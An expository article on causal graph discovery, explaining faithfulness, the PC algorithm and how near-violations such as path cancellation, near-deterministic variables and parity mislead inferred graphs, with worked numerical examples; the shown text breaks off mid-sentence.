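# Near-violations of faithfulness and inferring graph structure from approximate independencies

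## Why does inferring a graph from independencies require faithfulness?

Faithfulness is an assumption about graphical models, which use graphs to describe the dependencies among many variables. It holds when every independence in a probability distribution comes from the arrangement of arrows in the underlying graph rather than from a numerical coincidence. Researchers rely on it to infer a causal graph from observational data, which are collected without an experiment. If one draws the strengths of the arrows at random, the assumption almost never fails exactly. It nearly fails much more often, and a finite sample cannot distinguish a tiny dependence from none.

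### Graphs and the independencies they entail

A directed acyclic graph has a node for each variable and arrows between some pairs of nodes, with no route along the arrows from a node back to itself. If an arrow runs from X to Y, then X is a parent of Y, and the two are adjacent. Whatever one can reach from X by following arrows is a descendant of X. A Bayesian network adds probabilities to the graph: for each variable, a rule that gives its distribution once the values of its parents are fixed. The joint distribution is the product of these rules,

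P(X₁, …, Xₚ) = ∏ᵢ P(Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ).

X and Y are conditionally independent given Z when P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) P(y | z) for all values. Someone who already knows Z then learns nothing about Y from X.

*Causation, Prediction, and Search* (Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, 1993), which set out much of this theory, gives examples of how arrows produce such independencies. Striking a match heats its tip, and the hot tip catches fire. In this chain, X → Z → Y, the strike and the flame are dependent, but they are independent given the heat of the tip. In a mixed pile of lead and copper pennies, density and electrical conductivity are dependent because both follow from the metal. This is a fork, X ← Z → Y, and among the copper pennies alone the two properties are independent. In a collider, X → Z ← Y, the two causes are independent but become dependent given their common effect. For example, whether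 a car starts depends on its battery and its fuel, which are independent of each other. But if the car won't start, finding that the battery is fine makes an empty tank more likely.

The rule of d-separation extends this to graphs of any size. A path between X and Y, whichever way its arrows point, is blocked by a set S if it contains an intermediate non-collider that is in S, or a collider that is not in S and has no descendant in S. X and Y are d-separated given S if every path between them is blocked, and d-connected otherwise. For example, suppose a graph has two paths between X and Y, X → U ← Y and X ← W ← Z → V ← Y. With no conditioning, the colliders U and V block both paths, so X and Y are d-separated. Conditioning on V opens the longer path and connects them, and conditioning on Z as well blocks that path again. Enlarging the conditioning set can therefore create a dependence or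 remove one.

Under the Markov condition, every d-separation in the graph implies a conditional independence in the distribution. Any distribution that factorises as above satisfies this condition. Geiger, Pearl and Verma proved that d-separation is also complete, meaning that it finds all the independencies that follow from the Markov condition.

Graphs with the same d-separations form a Markov equivalence class, and independence tests can identify a graph only up to its class. The chain X → Z → Y, its reversal and the fork X ← Z → Y form one such class, because each entails only that X and Y are independent given Z. The collider X → Z ← Y is the only member of its class, because it makes X and Y independent without conditioning and dependent given Z. The general criterion, due to Frydenberg and to Verma and Pearl (1990) in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, is that two graphs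 are equivalent exactly when they have the same skeleton (the same edges, ignoring direction) and the same colliders between non-adjacent parents.

### Why the Markov condition excludes too little

Suppose an investigator knows the distribution perfectly and assumes only the Markov condition, under which d-separation in the graph implies independence in the distribution. If X and Y are dependent given S, she can conclude that the graph d-connects them given S. But if they are independent given S, she can conclude nothing about the graph, because she would need the converse, that independence implies d-separation.

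A complete graph has an arrow between every pair of variables. The chain rule of probability factorises any joint distribution according to such a graph, as P(X₁) P(X₂ | X₁) P(X₃ | X₁, X₂) and so on. The graph contains no d-separations, so the Markov condition places no constraint on the distribution. As *Conditions and Assumptions for Constraint-based Causal Structure Learning* (2021) points out, every distribution is therefore Markov to the complete graph. Under the Markov condition alone, even perfectly established independencies cannot rule out the complete graph, so an investigator can never show that the true graph is sparse.

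Faithfulness, the converse of the Markov condition, is the assumption that every conditional independence in the distribution corresponds to a d-separation in the graph. Some writers, including Spirtes and his co-authors, use the word for both conditions together. If the Markov condition and faithfulness both hold, two variables are conditionally independent exactly when they are d-separated, so an observed independence is evidence that the graph has no edge between them.

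A table that the statistician E. H. Simpson published in 1951, and that Spirtes and colleagues reanalyse, shows how faithfulness can determine the choice of graph and how that choice can be wrong. Of 12 untreated patients 6 survive, and of 40 treated patients 20 survive, so treatment and survival are independent. Within each sex, however, survival is higher with treatment, rising from 4 in 7 to 8 in 13 among the men and from 2 in 5 to 12 in 27 among the women. If these proportions are the true distribution, it is Markov to two quite different graphs. One is the complete graph in which sex influences both treatment and survival, and treatment influences survival. The other is a collider, in which treatment and survival both cause sex. Faithfulness selects the collider, because only in that graph are treatment and survival d-separated. Since it is absurd for treatment and survival to cause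 sex, anyone would keep the complete graph and accept that the independence is a coincidence. If we didn't know what the variables meant, we could not detect the mistake from the distribution.

The minimality condition is a weaker rule of parsimony than faithfulness. It rules out a graph only if the graph would still satisfy the Markov condition after an arrow was deleted. In Simpson's table, every arrow in the complete graph is necessary to satisfy the Markov condition, so minimality allows both graphs.

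### Linear Gaussian models and partial correlation

Much of the theory of near-violations concerns one family of models, the linear Gaussian structural equation models. Each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus independent, normally distributed noise:

Xⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢⱼ Xᵢ + εⱼ,

where the sum runs over the parents of Xⱼ and the coefficient aᵢⱼ is the strength of the arrow from Xᵢ to Xⱼ. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference*, work through the complete graph on three variables with noise of variance 1:

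X₁ = ε₁
X₂ = a₁₂X₁ + ε₂
X₃ = a₁₃X₁ + a₂₃X₂ + ε₃

Substituting the second equation into the third gives cov(X₁, X₃) = a₁₃ + a₁₂a₂₃. The first term comes from the direct arrow and the second from the path through X₂.

Partial correlation measures what remains of a correlation after one accounts for other variables. Predict X and Y as well as possible from the set S by linear regression, subtract the predictions, and correlate the remainders. For a single conditioning variable Z the result is

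ρ(X, Y | Z) = [ρ(X, Y) − ρ(X, Z) ρ(Y, Z)] / √[(1 − ρ(X, Z)²)(1 − ρ(Y, Z)²)],

and for larger sets one applies the formula repeatedly, adding one variable at a time. Set a₁₂ = a₂₃ = 1 and a₁₃ = 0 in the model above, which leaves the chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃. The correlations are then about 0.707 for X₁ and X₂, 0.816 for X₂ and X₃, and 0.577 for X₁ and X₃. Since 0.707 × 0.816 is 0.577, the numerator vanishes and X₁ and X₃ have partial correlation zero given X₂, as d-separation requires. For jointly normal variables a zero partial correlation is equivalent to conditional independence, which is why Kalisch and Bühlmann (2008), in *Estimating high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with the PC-algorithm*, can replace every question about independence with a question about one number.

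### The PC algorithm

The standard procedure for turning independencies into a graph is the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It relies on a consequence of faithfulness, that two variables are adjacent if and only if they are dependent given every subset of the other variables. The algorithm can therefore delete the edge between two variables once it finds one subset given which they are independent. It also assumes that no unmeasured variable is a common cause of two measured ones.

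1. Join every pair of variables by an undirected edge.
2. For each adjacent pair X and Y, look for a set S that makes them independent. Try the empty set first, then single variables, then pairs and so on, taking S only from the current neighbours of X or of Y. On finding such a set, delete the edge and record S.
3. Find each unshielded triple X – Z – Y, in which Z is adjacent to both ends and the ends are not adjacent to each other. If Z is not in the set recorded for X and Y, orient the triple as a collider, X → Z ← Y.
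4. Orient any further edge for which the opposite direction would create a new collider or a directed cycle.

The third step works because conditioning on Z can block or open the path between X and Y. If Z is a non-collider on that path, the path is open unless we condition on Z, so every set that separates X and Y must contain Z. If Z is a collider, conditioning on it opens the path, so every separating set must exclude Z.

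Spirtes and colleagues trace the procedure on five variables. In the true graph, B is adjacent to A, C and D without being a collider, and arrows from C and D meet at E. The procedure starts from the complete graph, which has ten edges. No pair is independent without conditioning, so the first round deletes nothing. Conditioning on B alone separates A from C, A from D, A from E, and C from D, which removes four edges. Conditioning on C and D together separates B from E and removes a fifth. The five remaining edges are the true skeleton. The set that separated C and D is {B}, which does not contain E, so the algorithm orients the triple C – E – D as C → E ← D. The same set does contain B, so B is not a collider in the triple C – B – D. The three edges at B stay undirected. At most one arrow can point into B, so four graphs fit this output, and they form the equivalence class.

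Starting with small conditioning sets greatly reduces the amount of data needed. With 37 variables of three values each, testing one pair given all the others would require comparing frequencies across 3³⁵ combinations of values, and even a huge sample would contain only a tiny fraction of them.

If the distribution is faithful and every judgement about independence is correct, the algorithm returns the correct equivalence class. With data, it has to make these judgements using a statistical test, so it treats variables as independent when their dependence is too weak for the test to detect. Kalisch and Bühlmann transform the estimated partial correlation ρ̂ into z = ½ ln[(1 + ρ̂)/(1 − ρ̂)] and delete the edge when √(n − |S| − 3) · |z| falls below a cut-off, where n is the sample size and |S| the number of conditioning variables. With 1,000 observations, one conditioning variable and the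 usual 5% significance level, the edge is deleted whenever |ρ̂| is below about 0.062.

### The classical defence: unfaithful parameters have measure zero

The standard justification for assuming that a distribution is faithful is a theorem by Spirtes and colleagues. They proved that in a linear model, the coefficients and noise variances that produce a vanishing partial correlation that the graph does not entail form a set of Lebesgue measure zero.

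Lebesgue measure is the general name for length, area and volume. In the three-variable model, the coefficients a₁₂, a₁₃ and a₂₃ are the coordinates of a point in a cube. X₁ and X₃ are independent only where a₁₃ = −a₁₂a₂₃, which is a curved surface in the cube. The complete graph has no d-separations, so every independence violates faithfulness. Uhler and colleagues list six surfaces where this happens, one for each pair of variables with and without conditioning on the third. These surfaces have area but no volume, so a point chosen at random from the cube has probability zero of lying on any of them, even though they contain infinitely many points.

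Spirtes and his co-authors expected the same result for discrete variables but did not prove it. *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks* (Meek, 1995) proved it with an argument that covers both cases. Any independence that the graph does not entail holds only where some polynomial in the parameters equals zero. Some choice of parameters makes the variables dependent, so the polynomial is not zero everywhere, and the set where it is zero has measure zero. A finite graph has finitely many possible independencies, so the full set of unfaithful parameters also has measure zero. Parameters drawn from any smooth distribution over their possible values therefore give an unfaithful network with probability zero. The simplest example is a single arrow X → Y between two yes-or-no variables. Let p₀ and p₁ be the probabilities that Y is "yes" when X is "no" and when X is "yes". If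 both values of X occur, X and Y are independent only if p₀ = p₁. These points form the diagonal of the square of possible (p₀, p₁) pairs, which has zero area.

*Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (Boeken, Forré and Mooij, 2026) extends the defence beyond these two families. It proves that the faithful distributions form a dense, open set among all distributions that are Markov to a given graph, where the distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for any event. Because the set is dense, there are faithful distributions arbitrarily close to every unfaithful one. Because it is open, each faithful distribution has some margin around it within which every other distribution that is Markov to the graph is also faithful, but the theorem puts no lower limit on the width of that margin.

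Meek remarked in the same paper that the interesting questions about learning from samples concern near violations of faithfulness. Unlike exact violations, near violations fill a positive volume of the parameter space.

### Two measures of "almost independent"

To speak of near violations one needs a scale. For Gaussian variables the natural choice is |ρ|, the absolute partial correlation. The other common choice, conditional mutual information, applies to variables of any kind:

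I(X; Y | Z) = E[ln( p(X, Y | Z) / (p(X | Z) p(Y | Z)) )],

where E is the average over the joint distribution. It is the average amount that X reveals about Y to someone who already knows Z, in units called nats when the logarithm is natural, and it is zero exactly when X and Y are conditionally independent given Z. A standard test for categorical data, the G² test, uses the same quantity: its statistic is 2n times the mutual information estimated from the sample.

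For Gaussian variables each measure determines the other. Mutual information equals the entropy of X plus the entropy of Y minus their joint entropy. A normal variable with variance σ² has entropy ½ ln(2πeσ²), and for a pair one replaces the variance with the determinant of the covariance matrix, σ_X² σ_Y² (1 − ρ²), and 2πe with its square. Everything cancels except the last factor:

I = −½ ln(1 − ρ²).

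The same formula holds given Z, with ρ as the partial correlation, because the conditional covariances in a Gaussian distribution do not depend on the value of Z.

For Gaussian variables, a partial correlation of 0.1 corresponds to a conditional mutual information of −½ ln(0.99), or about 0.005 nats, and 0.01 nats corresponds to |ρ| = √(1 − e^(−0.02)), or about 0.14. When ρ is small, the information is close to ρ²/2, so a tenfold drop in correlation reduces it about a hundredfold. A tolerance that looks strict in nats can therefore allow a correlation that is easy to detect in a modest sample. The conversion fails outside the Gaussian family. For example, if X is normal with mean zero and Y = X², their correlation is zero although X determines Y.

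## How can connected variables look independent, and what does that do to the inferred graph?

Five mechanisms can make the dependence between d-connected variables too small for the PC algorithm to detect: a weak arrow, attenuation along a path, cancellation between paths, a near-deterministic relation, and parity. Weak arrows and attenuation hide only small effects, but cancellation, near-deterministic relations and parity can hide large ones.

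The smallest correlation that PC can reliably detect depends on the sample size. PC tests a transformed correlation z, whose standard error is 1/√(n − |S| − 3), where n is the sample size and |S| is the number of variables conditioned on. For a test at the 5% level to detect a dependence in 80% of samples, the true z must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. When the true correlation ρ is small, z is almost equal to ρ, so the required sample size is about 7.85/ρ². Detecting a correlation of 0.1 at this rate takes about 780 observations, and detecting a correlation of 0.01 takes about 78,000.

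### Weak arrows and long paths

Suppose Y = 0.05X + noise, where X and the noise both have variance 1. The correlation between X and Y is about 0.05, and detecting it takes about 3,100 observations. With a few hundred, the PC algorithm will usually delete the edge between them. The missed effect is small, since raising X by one standard deviation raises Y by about 0.05 standard deviations.

"Small" here means relative to the variation in the data. If every patient in a hospital receives almost the same dose of a drug, the dose may have a correlation of only 0.05 with recovery, even though doubling it would greatly affect recovery. In the extreme case the cause is constant, and Boeken and colleagues list constant variables among the sources of unfaithfulness.

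Attenuation occurs when every arrow on a path is detectable but the dependence between the path's ends is not. In a linear Gaussian chain, the correlation between the two ends is the product of the correlations along the links, so three links of correlation 0.3 give 0.027. About 85 observations are enough to detect one link, but detecting the dependence between the ends takes about 10,800. Missing this dependence does no harm in the chain W → X → Y → Z. PC deletes the edge W – Z too early, with an empty separating set, but the true graph has no such edge. W and Z also have no common neighbour, so PC never uses their separating set to orient edges.

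A chain of two links can lead to a worse error. Faltenbacher, Wahl and colleagues (2025), in *How PC-based Methods Err*, consider X → Y → Z with both coefficients equal to 0.2 and noise of variance 1. The correlation is about 0.2 across each link, but only 0.039 between X and Z. With 1,000 observations, PC almost always finds both links, but its test misses the dependence between X and Z about three times in four. PC then records that the empty set separates X and Z. Since Y is not in this set, PC orients the triple as a collider, X → Y ← Z. This reverses the arrow from Y to Z, which is five times as strong as the effect of X on Z that the test missed.

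With categorical variables, a chain of two strong arrows can leave the variables at its ends independent. Suppose a tram strike makes commuters switch from the tram to the bus without changing how many stay at home, and whether a desk is occupied depends only on whether its owner stayed at home. The strike affects mode of travel (which includes staying at home), and mode of travel affects whether the desk is occupied, but the strike has no effect on whether the desk is occupied. Ramsey, Spirtes and Zhang (2012), in *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference*, use chains of this kind to show that PC can declare a false collider even with unlimited data. They add that PC is prone to error at realistic sample sizes when a chain comes close to this pattern or contains one very weak edge.

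### Cancellation between two paths

Cancellation can occur when two variables are connected by more than one path. Take three variables with independent noise terms of variance 1:

X₁ = e₁
X₂ = 0.8X₁ + e₂
X₃ = −0.39X₁ + 0.5X₂ + e₃

X₁ lowers X₃ directly and raises it through X₂. Substituting the second equation into the third gives

X₃ = (−0.39 + 0.5 × 0.8)X₁ + 0.5e₂ + e₃ = 0.01X₁ + 0.5e₂ + e₃.

The covariance of X₁ and X₃ is therefore 0.01. The variance of X₃ is 0.0001 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.2501, so the correlation is 0.01/√1.2501, or about 0.009. All the other correlations in the model are substantial:

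| Pair | Correlation | Partial correlation given the third variable |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| X₂ and X₃ | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| X₁ and X₃ | 0.009 | −0.29 |

Detecting the correlation of 0.009 at the 5% level with 80% power takes about 98,000 observations. With 1,000 observations, the test rejects independence about 6% of the time, barely more than the 5% expected if the variables were independent. With 10,000, it does so about 15% of the time. If the direct coefficient were −0.399 instead of −0.39, the cancellation would be slightly closer and the required sample would be nearly ten million.

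Suppose an investigator has 1,000 observations and runs PC.

1. PC starts with all three edges and an empty conditioning set. It finds that X₁ and X₂ are dependent, and so are X₂ and X₃. It detects no dependence between X₁ and X₃, so it deletes that edge and records the empty set.
2. It tests the two remaining edges given the third variable. The partial correlations are 0.66 and 0.45, so it keeps both.
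3. The triple X₁ – X₂ – X₃ is now unshielded, and X₂ is not in the set recorded for X₁ and X₃. PC orients the triple as a collider, X₁ → X₂ ← X₃.

The inferred graph omits the arrow X₁ → X₃ and reverses the arrow X₂ → X₃. In the true model, an intervention that raises X₂ by one unit raises X₃ by 0.5. In the inferred graph, X₃ is a cause of X₂, so the investigator would predict no change in X₃. If she then fits coefficients to the inferred graph, she will conclude that raising X₃ by one unit raises X₂ by 0.4, although it has no effect on X₂. The inferred graph also implies that changing X₁ does not affect X₃. This is nearly right if she lets X₂ respond, because X₃ then moves by only 0.01 per unit change in X₁. But if she holds X₂ fixed, raising X₁ by one unit lowers X₃ by 0.39.

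She could not detect the error from the test results. If PC had also tested X₁ and X₃ given X₂, it would have found a clear dependence, as a collider at X₂ implies. Faltenbacher and colleagues make this point with an exact cancellation, in which Z = X + noise and Y = 2X − 2Z + noise. Some distribution that is faithful to the false collider has the same dependencies and independencies, so checking them cannot reveal the error.

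Knowing the causal order would have prevented this error. Uhler and colleagues observe that an investigator who knew that X₁ comes before X₂ and X₂ before X₃ would only have to test whether each coefficient is zero. She would look for the arrow from X₁ to X₃ by testing their partial correlation given X₂, which is −0.29 and would take about 90 observations to detect. PC does not use the order, so one misleading separating set is enough to make it delete the edge.

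In this model, the coefficients happen to produce a near-cancellation, but a control system produces one by design. For example, a thermostat turns up the heating to offset an open window.

### Cancellation through a common effect

Conditioning can cause a cancellation that is absent from the unconditional correlations. In the general three-variable model with coefficients aᵢⱼ, Uhler and colleagues note that X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₃ when a₁₂ = a₁₃a₂₃. This equality almost holds if a₁₃ = 0.8, a₂₃ = 0.5 and a₁₂ = 0.39, since the product a₁₃a₂₃ is 0.40.

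X₁ and X₂ have a correlation of 0.36 because of the arrow between them. Both also raise X₃, which by itself would make a high X₁ tend to accompany a low X₂ among cases with the same value of X₃. This negative dependence offsets the positive one almost exactly, so the partial correlation given X₃ is about −0.007. Detecting it would take about 176,000 observations.

With a smaller sample, PC finds every pair dependent in its first round. In the second, it deletes the edge X₁ – X₂ and records {X₃} as the separating set. Because X₃ is in that set, PC treats it as a non-collider on X₁ – X₃ – X₂ and leaves both edges undirected. X₃ is an effect of both X₁ and X₂ in the true graph, but in every graph that fits the output it is a cause of at least one of them.

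X₁ and X₃ can be unconditionally independent only if the product of the three coefficients is negative, whereas X₁ and X₂ can be independent given X₃ only if it is positive. Knowing that all the effects in a system are positive therefore rules out the first cancellation but not the second.

### Near-copies

Two variables that carry almost the same information can each make the other seem irrelevant. Let D be the outdoor temperature, A the sales of cold drinks, B the reading of an accurate thermometer and C the electricity used for cooling. The true graph has arrows from D to A, B and C. Suppose D has variance 1, A and C each equal D plus noise of variance 1, and B equals D plus noise of variance 0.01.

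A and C have a correlation of 0.5 and are independent given D, as the graph requires. They are d-connected given B, because B is not on the path A ← D → C. But B, the thermometer reading, measures the temperature D almost exactly, so the partial correlation of A and C given B is only 0.0098, which takes about 82,000 observations to detect. If B were a perfect copy of D, A and C would be exactly independent given B, which is another of Boeken and colleagues' examples of unfaithfulness.

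The graph PC infers depends on the sample size. With 5,000 observations, PC keeps the true edges A – D and C – D, and A and C pass its test for independence given B about nine times in ten. When they pass and PC has tried B before D, it records {B} as the separating set. Because D is not in that set, PC orients the triple as A → D ← C and infers that drink sales and electricity use determine the temperature. Both arrows point the wrong way, and the true edges each have a coefficient of 1.

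With only 200 observations, PC can leave A with no neighbours, although D and B each predict it well. A and D have a correlation of 0.71, but their partial correlation given B is 0.099, because B already carries nearly all the information that D has about A. The test misses this remaining dependence about seven times in ten, and PC then deletes the true edge A – D. It also correctly deletes A – B, because A and B are independent given D. *A Review on Algorithms for Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (2016) lists "equivalent edges", a name for this sort of interchangeability between B and D, among the violations that PC fails to detect when it deletes edges.

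If D is unmeasured, its near-copy B takes its place in the inferred graph. PC runs on A, B and C, finds A and C independent given B, and returns A – B – C with B as a non-collider. In every graph that fits this output, the thermometer causes drink sales or electricity use. Near-deterministic relations also matter for natural latents, which are variables that one can recover, at least approximately, from each of several parts of the data.

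### Parity

A staircase light often has one switch at the top and another at the bottom, and it is on when the switches are in different positions. If X₁ and X₂ are the switch positions and X₃ is the state of the light, each coded as 0 or 1, then X₃ = X₁ xor X₂, which equals 1 when exactly one of X₁ and X₂ is 1. If each switch is up half the time, independently of the other, then knowing the position of one switch doesn't help predict whether the light is on. All three pairs of variables are independent, yet any two of the variables determine the third. The mutual information I(X₁; X₃) is 0, but the conditional mutual information I(X₁; X₃ | X₂) is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, the maximum for a binary variable.

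PC deletes all three edges in its first round, before conditioning on any variable, and returns a graph with no edges. This graph is accurate about the average effect of X₂, which is zero because the light is on half the time whether X₂ is set to 0 or 1. But when the other switch is held fixed, flipping X₂ always changes the light.

The problem also arises when the rule is noisy rather than deterministic. *Unfaithful Probability Distributions in Binary Triple of Causality Directed Acyclic Graph* (Liu, 2025) gives an example in which each of the eight combinations of values has probability 1/16 or 3/16. Z equals 1 with probability 3/4 when X and Y agree and 1/4 when they differ. X and Z have a correlation of −0.5 when Y is 0 and +0.5 when Y is 1. The two correlations average to zero, so parity can be thought of as a cancellation between the two values of Y, rather than between paths as in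 the linear example.

Exact parity requires exactly balanced inputs, but slightly unbalanced ones produce near-parity. If the staircase switch X₂ is up 50.5% of the time, the correlation between X₁ and X₃ is −0.01, and detecting it takes about 78,000 observations. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) calls xor the textbook case of a violation that can be detected by testing a variable against a pair of others jointly. Partial correlation cannot detect the violation, because it is zero here even after conditioning. Linear Gaussian models never produce parity, since jointly normal variables that are pairwise independent are also mutually independent.

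### How one wrong deletion spreads

Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, distinguish two kinds of testing error by their effects on the graph. Finding a dependence where there is none leaves a false edge. Missing a real dependence removes a true edge and can also prevent PC from finding the separating sets it needs to orient other edges.

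Adding one variable to the cancellation example shows how this happens. Let W be independent of X₁, with variance 1, and let it affect X₂ with a coefficient of 0.8:

X₂ = 0.8X₁ + 0.8W + e₂
X₃ = −0.39X₁ + 0.5X₂ + e₃

If every independence test were correct, PC would recover this graph completely. It would find that X₁ and W are independent and that W and X₃ are independent given {X₁, X₂}. The first result implies that X₂ is a collider, X₁ → X₂ ← W. The second implies that X₂ is not a collider between W and X₃, which gives X₂ → X₃. The last edge must then be X₁ → X₃, because the reverse direction would create a cycle.

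Now suppose that PC misses the dependence between X₁ and X₃, whose correlation is about 0.008, and that every other test is correct. X₁ is then no longer a neighbour of X₃, and it is not a neighbour of W because W and X₁ are independent. PC chooses conditioning sets for W and X₃ only from their current neighbours, so it never uses {X₁, X₂}, the only set that separates them. It does condition on X₂ alone, but this makes W and X₁ dependent. Because X₁ affects X₃, W and X₃ then have a partial correlation of 0.12. PC will almost always detect this with 1,000 observations, so it keeps the false edge W – X₃.

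X₁ and X₃ now have an empty separating set, so PC also wrongly orients X₃ → X₂. Because of a single test, the final graph lacks the true edge X₁ → X₃, reverses X₂ → X₃ and contains a false edge between W and X₃.

Deletions can also make the result depend on the order of the variables, since each deletion changes the conditioning sets available for the next test. A common variant called PC-stable updates the neighbours only after finishing all the tests with conditioning sets of one size. This makes the skeleton independent of the order, but it would not help here, because PC deletes X₁ – X₃ while the conditioning set is empty and the test it later omits conditions on two variables.

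When PC wrongly declares a collider, it can also misdirect edges much further away. Faltenbacher and colleagues describe a chain of variables X₁ – X₂ – … – X₆ in which PC has found one collider at X₃, formed by two side variables, and another at X₆. All the other triples are non-colliders, so an arrow into X₃ forces the edges beyond it to point away from X₃. The collider at X₃ therefore directs the edges between X₃ and X₆ to the right, while the collider at X₆ directs them to the left. At least one of the classifications must be wrong. If the collider at X₃ is wrong, the arrows X₃ → X₂ → X₁ are also unjustified, even though no contradiction appears on that side of the graph.

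*Estimating and Controlling the False Discovery Rate for the PC Algorithm* (2016) proposes a version of PC that treats conflicts of this kind as signs of a missed dependence. It marks the conflicting edges as ambiguous and orients no further edges from them. Faltenbacher and colleagues look for subtler signs by checking whether each test result agrees with the finished graph. In one of their examples, X affects Y directly with a coefficient of 2, and the path X → Z → W → Y cancels this effect exactly. PC deletes the edge between X and Y because they test as independent, but it returns the undirected chain X – Z – W – Y, in which they are d-connected. In simulations of this model, about 88% of the test results agreed with the output graph, and this share was nearly the same with 100 observations as with 10,000.

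The check finds no conflict in either the three-variable cancellation or the version with W, because every test PC runs there agrees with the graph it returns. Choosing a graph by its overall agreement with the tests doesn't necessarily help. *On Different Notions of Redundancy in Conditional-Independence-Based Discovery of Graphical Models* (2025) gives a case in which, after a single wrong test result, a different graph perfectly explains the observed independencies. A method that picks the graph with the fewest contradictions would then choose the wrong graph over the true one.

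## Why is exact faithfulness not enough for finite data, and what does strong faithfulness add?

More data eventually corrects the cancellation error, but the closer the cancellation is to exact, the more data it takes. With a direct coefficient of −0.3999 instead of −0.39, detecting the dependence between X₁ and X₃ would take about a billion observations instead of 98,000. Both distributions are faithful, so the PC algorithm returns the correct graph for either one once the sample is large enough. But no single sample size is large enough for every faithful distribution, because the cancellation can always be closer to exact.

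### Pointwise and uniform consistency

A procedure is pointwise consistent if, for each allowed distribution P, the probability of a wrong answer goes to zero as the sample size n grows. It is uniformly consistent if the worst-case probability goes to zero:

lim sup Pⁿ(wrong answer) = 0 as n → ∞,

where the supremum is over all allowed distributions and Pⁿ is the distribution of a sample of n independent observations.

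PC is pointwise consistent for faithful Gaussian distributions if its cut-off shrinks at a suitable rate. For example, suppose PC treats a partial correlation as zero when the estimate is below n^(−1/4), which is 0.1 for 10,000 observations. Sampling errors shrink faster, at the rate n^(−1/2), so PC eventually stops treating zeros as dependences. The cut-off also eventually falls below any given non-zero partial correlation. At every sample size, however, some faithful distributions have a non-zero partial correlation far below the cut-off, and PC will almost certainly infer the wrong graph for those.

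Only uniform consistency lets an investigator choose in advance a sample size that keeps the error below, for example, 5% whatever the truth is. Zhang and Spirtes, in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2003), point out that the error of a merely pointwise consistent procedure depends on the value of the causal effect, which the investigator is trying to find out.

Zhang and Spirtes study tests of whether a causal effect has a given value. A test can accept the value, reject it or return "no conclusion", and only a wrong acceptance or rejection is an error. The "no conclusion" option is necessary because some distributions fit several graphs that imply different effects. Uniform consistency requires wrong acceptances to become rare only when the true effect differs from the given value by at least some fixed amount δ. A test that always returned "no conclusion"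 would never be wrong, so they also require the probability of an informative answer to tend to one for at least one distribution.

### Two graphs that finite data cannot tell apart

Robins, Scheines, Spirtes and Wasserman (2003), in *Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, proved that the Markov condition and faithfulness are not enough for uniformly consistent causal inference if the time order of the variables is unknown or there may be hidden common causes. A faithful distribution can lie arbitrarily close to one that a different graph generates, and the two graphs can imply different causal effects.

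Zhang and Spirtes explain the problem with two graphs on four variables, each scaled to have variance 1. In the first graph, X₁ and X₂ are independent causes of X₃, which causes X₄:

X₃ = αX₁ + βX₂ + ε₃
X₄ = γX₃ + ε₄

In the second graph, X₁ and X₂ cause both of the other variables, and the arrow between X₃ and X₄ points the other way:

X₄ = mX₁ + nX₂ + ε₄
X₃ = fX₁ + gX₂ + hX₄ + ε₃

The coefficient n is unrelated to the sample size. Raising X₃ by one unit raises X₄ by γ in the first model and has no effect on it in the second. In the first model, X₁ is independent of X₂, and X₄ is independent of both given X₃. No other graph faithfully generates these independencies, so an investigator with unlimited data could identify the first graph.

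With a finite sample, one can make the second model imitate the first.

1. Set α = β = 0.5 and γ = 0.6 in the first model. X₁ and X₂ then each have a correlation of 0.5 with X₃ and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 with X₄, and X₃ has a correlation of 0.6 with X₄.
2. In the second model, the correlations of X₁ and X₂ with X₄ are m and n. If both were exactly 0.3, one could choose f, g and h to reproduce every correlation in the first model. The distribution would then be unfaithful to the second graph, because X₁ and X₄ would be independent given X₃ despite the arrow between them.
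3. Set m = n = 0.301 instead. With f and g at about 0.390 and h at about 0.365, the correlations with X₃ are still exactly 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. The distribution is now faithful to the second graph, and only two of its correlations differ from those in the first model, each by 0.001.

To show that no procedure can separate the two models, Zhang and Spirtes use two measures of how far apart distributions are. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of their densities, and for n independent observations it is n times the divergence for one. Pinsker's inequality connects them:

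total variation ≤ √(KL/2).

(Zhang and Spirtes print the bound as ½√KL, which is slightly too small, but their argument only needs the distance to vanish along with the divergence.)

In the example, the divergence between the models is about 0.0000031 nats per observation. For 1,000 observations it is 0.0031, so the total variation distance is at most 0.04. The probability of any event, including a procedure reporting an effect of 0.6, therefore differs by at most 0.04 between the models. If a procedure reports 0.6 with probability 0.95 under the first model, it does so with probability at least 0.91 under the second, where the effect is zero.

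With 100,000 observations, the bound rises to about 0.4, so the data may begin to distinguish the models. But setting m and n to 0.3001 brings the bound back to 0.04. For any sample size, some faithful version of the second model is close enough to the first to mislead any procedure that would confirm the effect in the first.

Averin and colleagues list correct test decisions as an assumption of causal discovery separate from faithfulness. They consider it the most fragile assumption in practice, but also the one the analyst can control, by choosing the test, significance level and sample size. The four-variable example shows that this control is limited, because the bound holds for every procedure, including those that score whole graphs instead of testing independencies one by one. As in the cancellation example, knowing the causal order would help, because an investigator who knew that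 X₃ came before X₄ could rule out the second graph.

### λ-strong-faithfulness

Zhang and Spirtes restore uniform consistency by excluding distributions that are nearly unfaithful. They call a Gaussian distribution λ-strong-faithful to a graph if, for every pair of variables a and b and every set C of other variables,

a and b are d-connected given C if and only if |ρ(a, b | C)| > λ,

where λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If λ is zero, this is ordinary faithfulness. The distribution with m = n = 0.301 is faithful but not 0.01-strong-faithful, because X₁ and X₄ have a partial correlation of only 0.0014 given X₃.

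Their second theorem states that if the Markov condition and λ-strong-faithfulness hold, for any λ above zero, there is a uniformly consistent test of whether the true graph belongs to a given Markov equivalence class. The test never has to answer "no conclusion". Its construction resembles what PC does:

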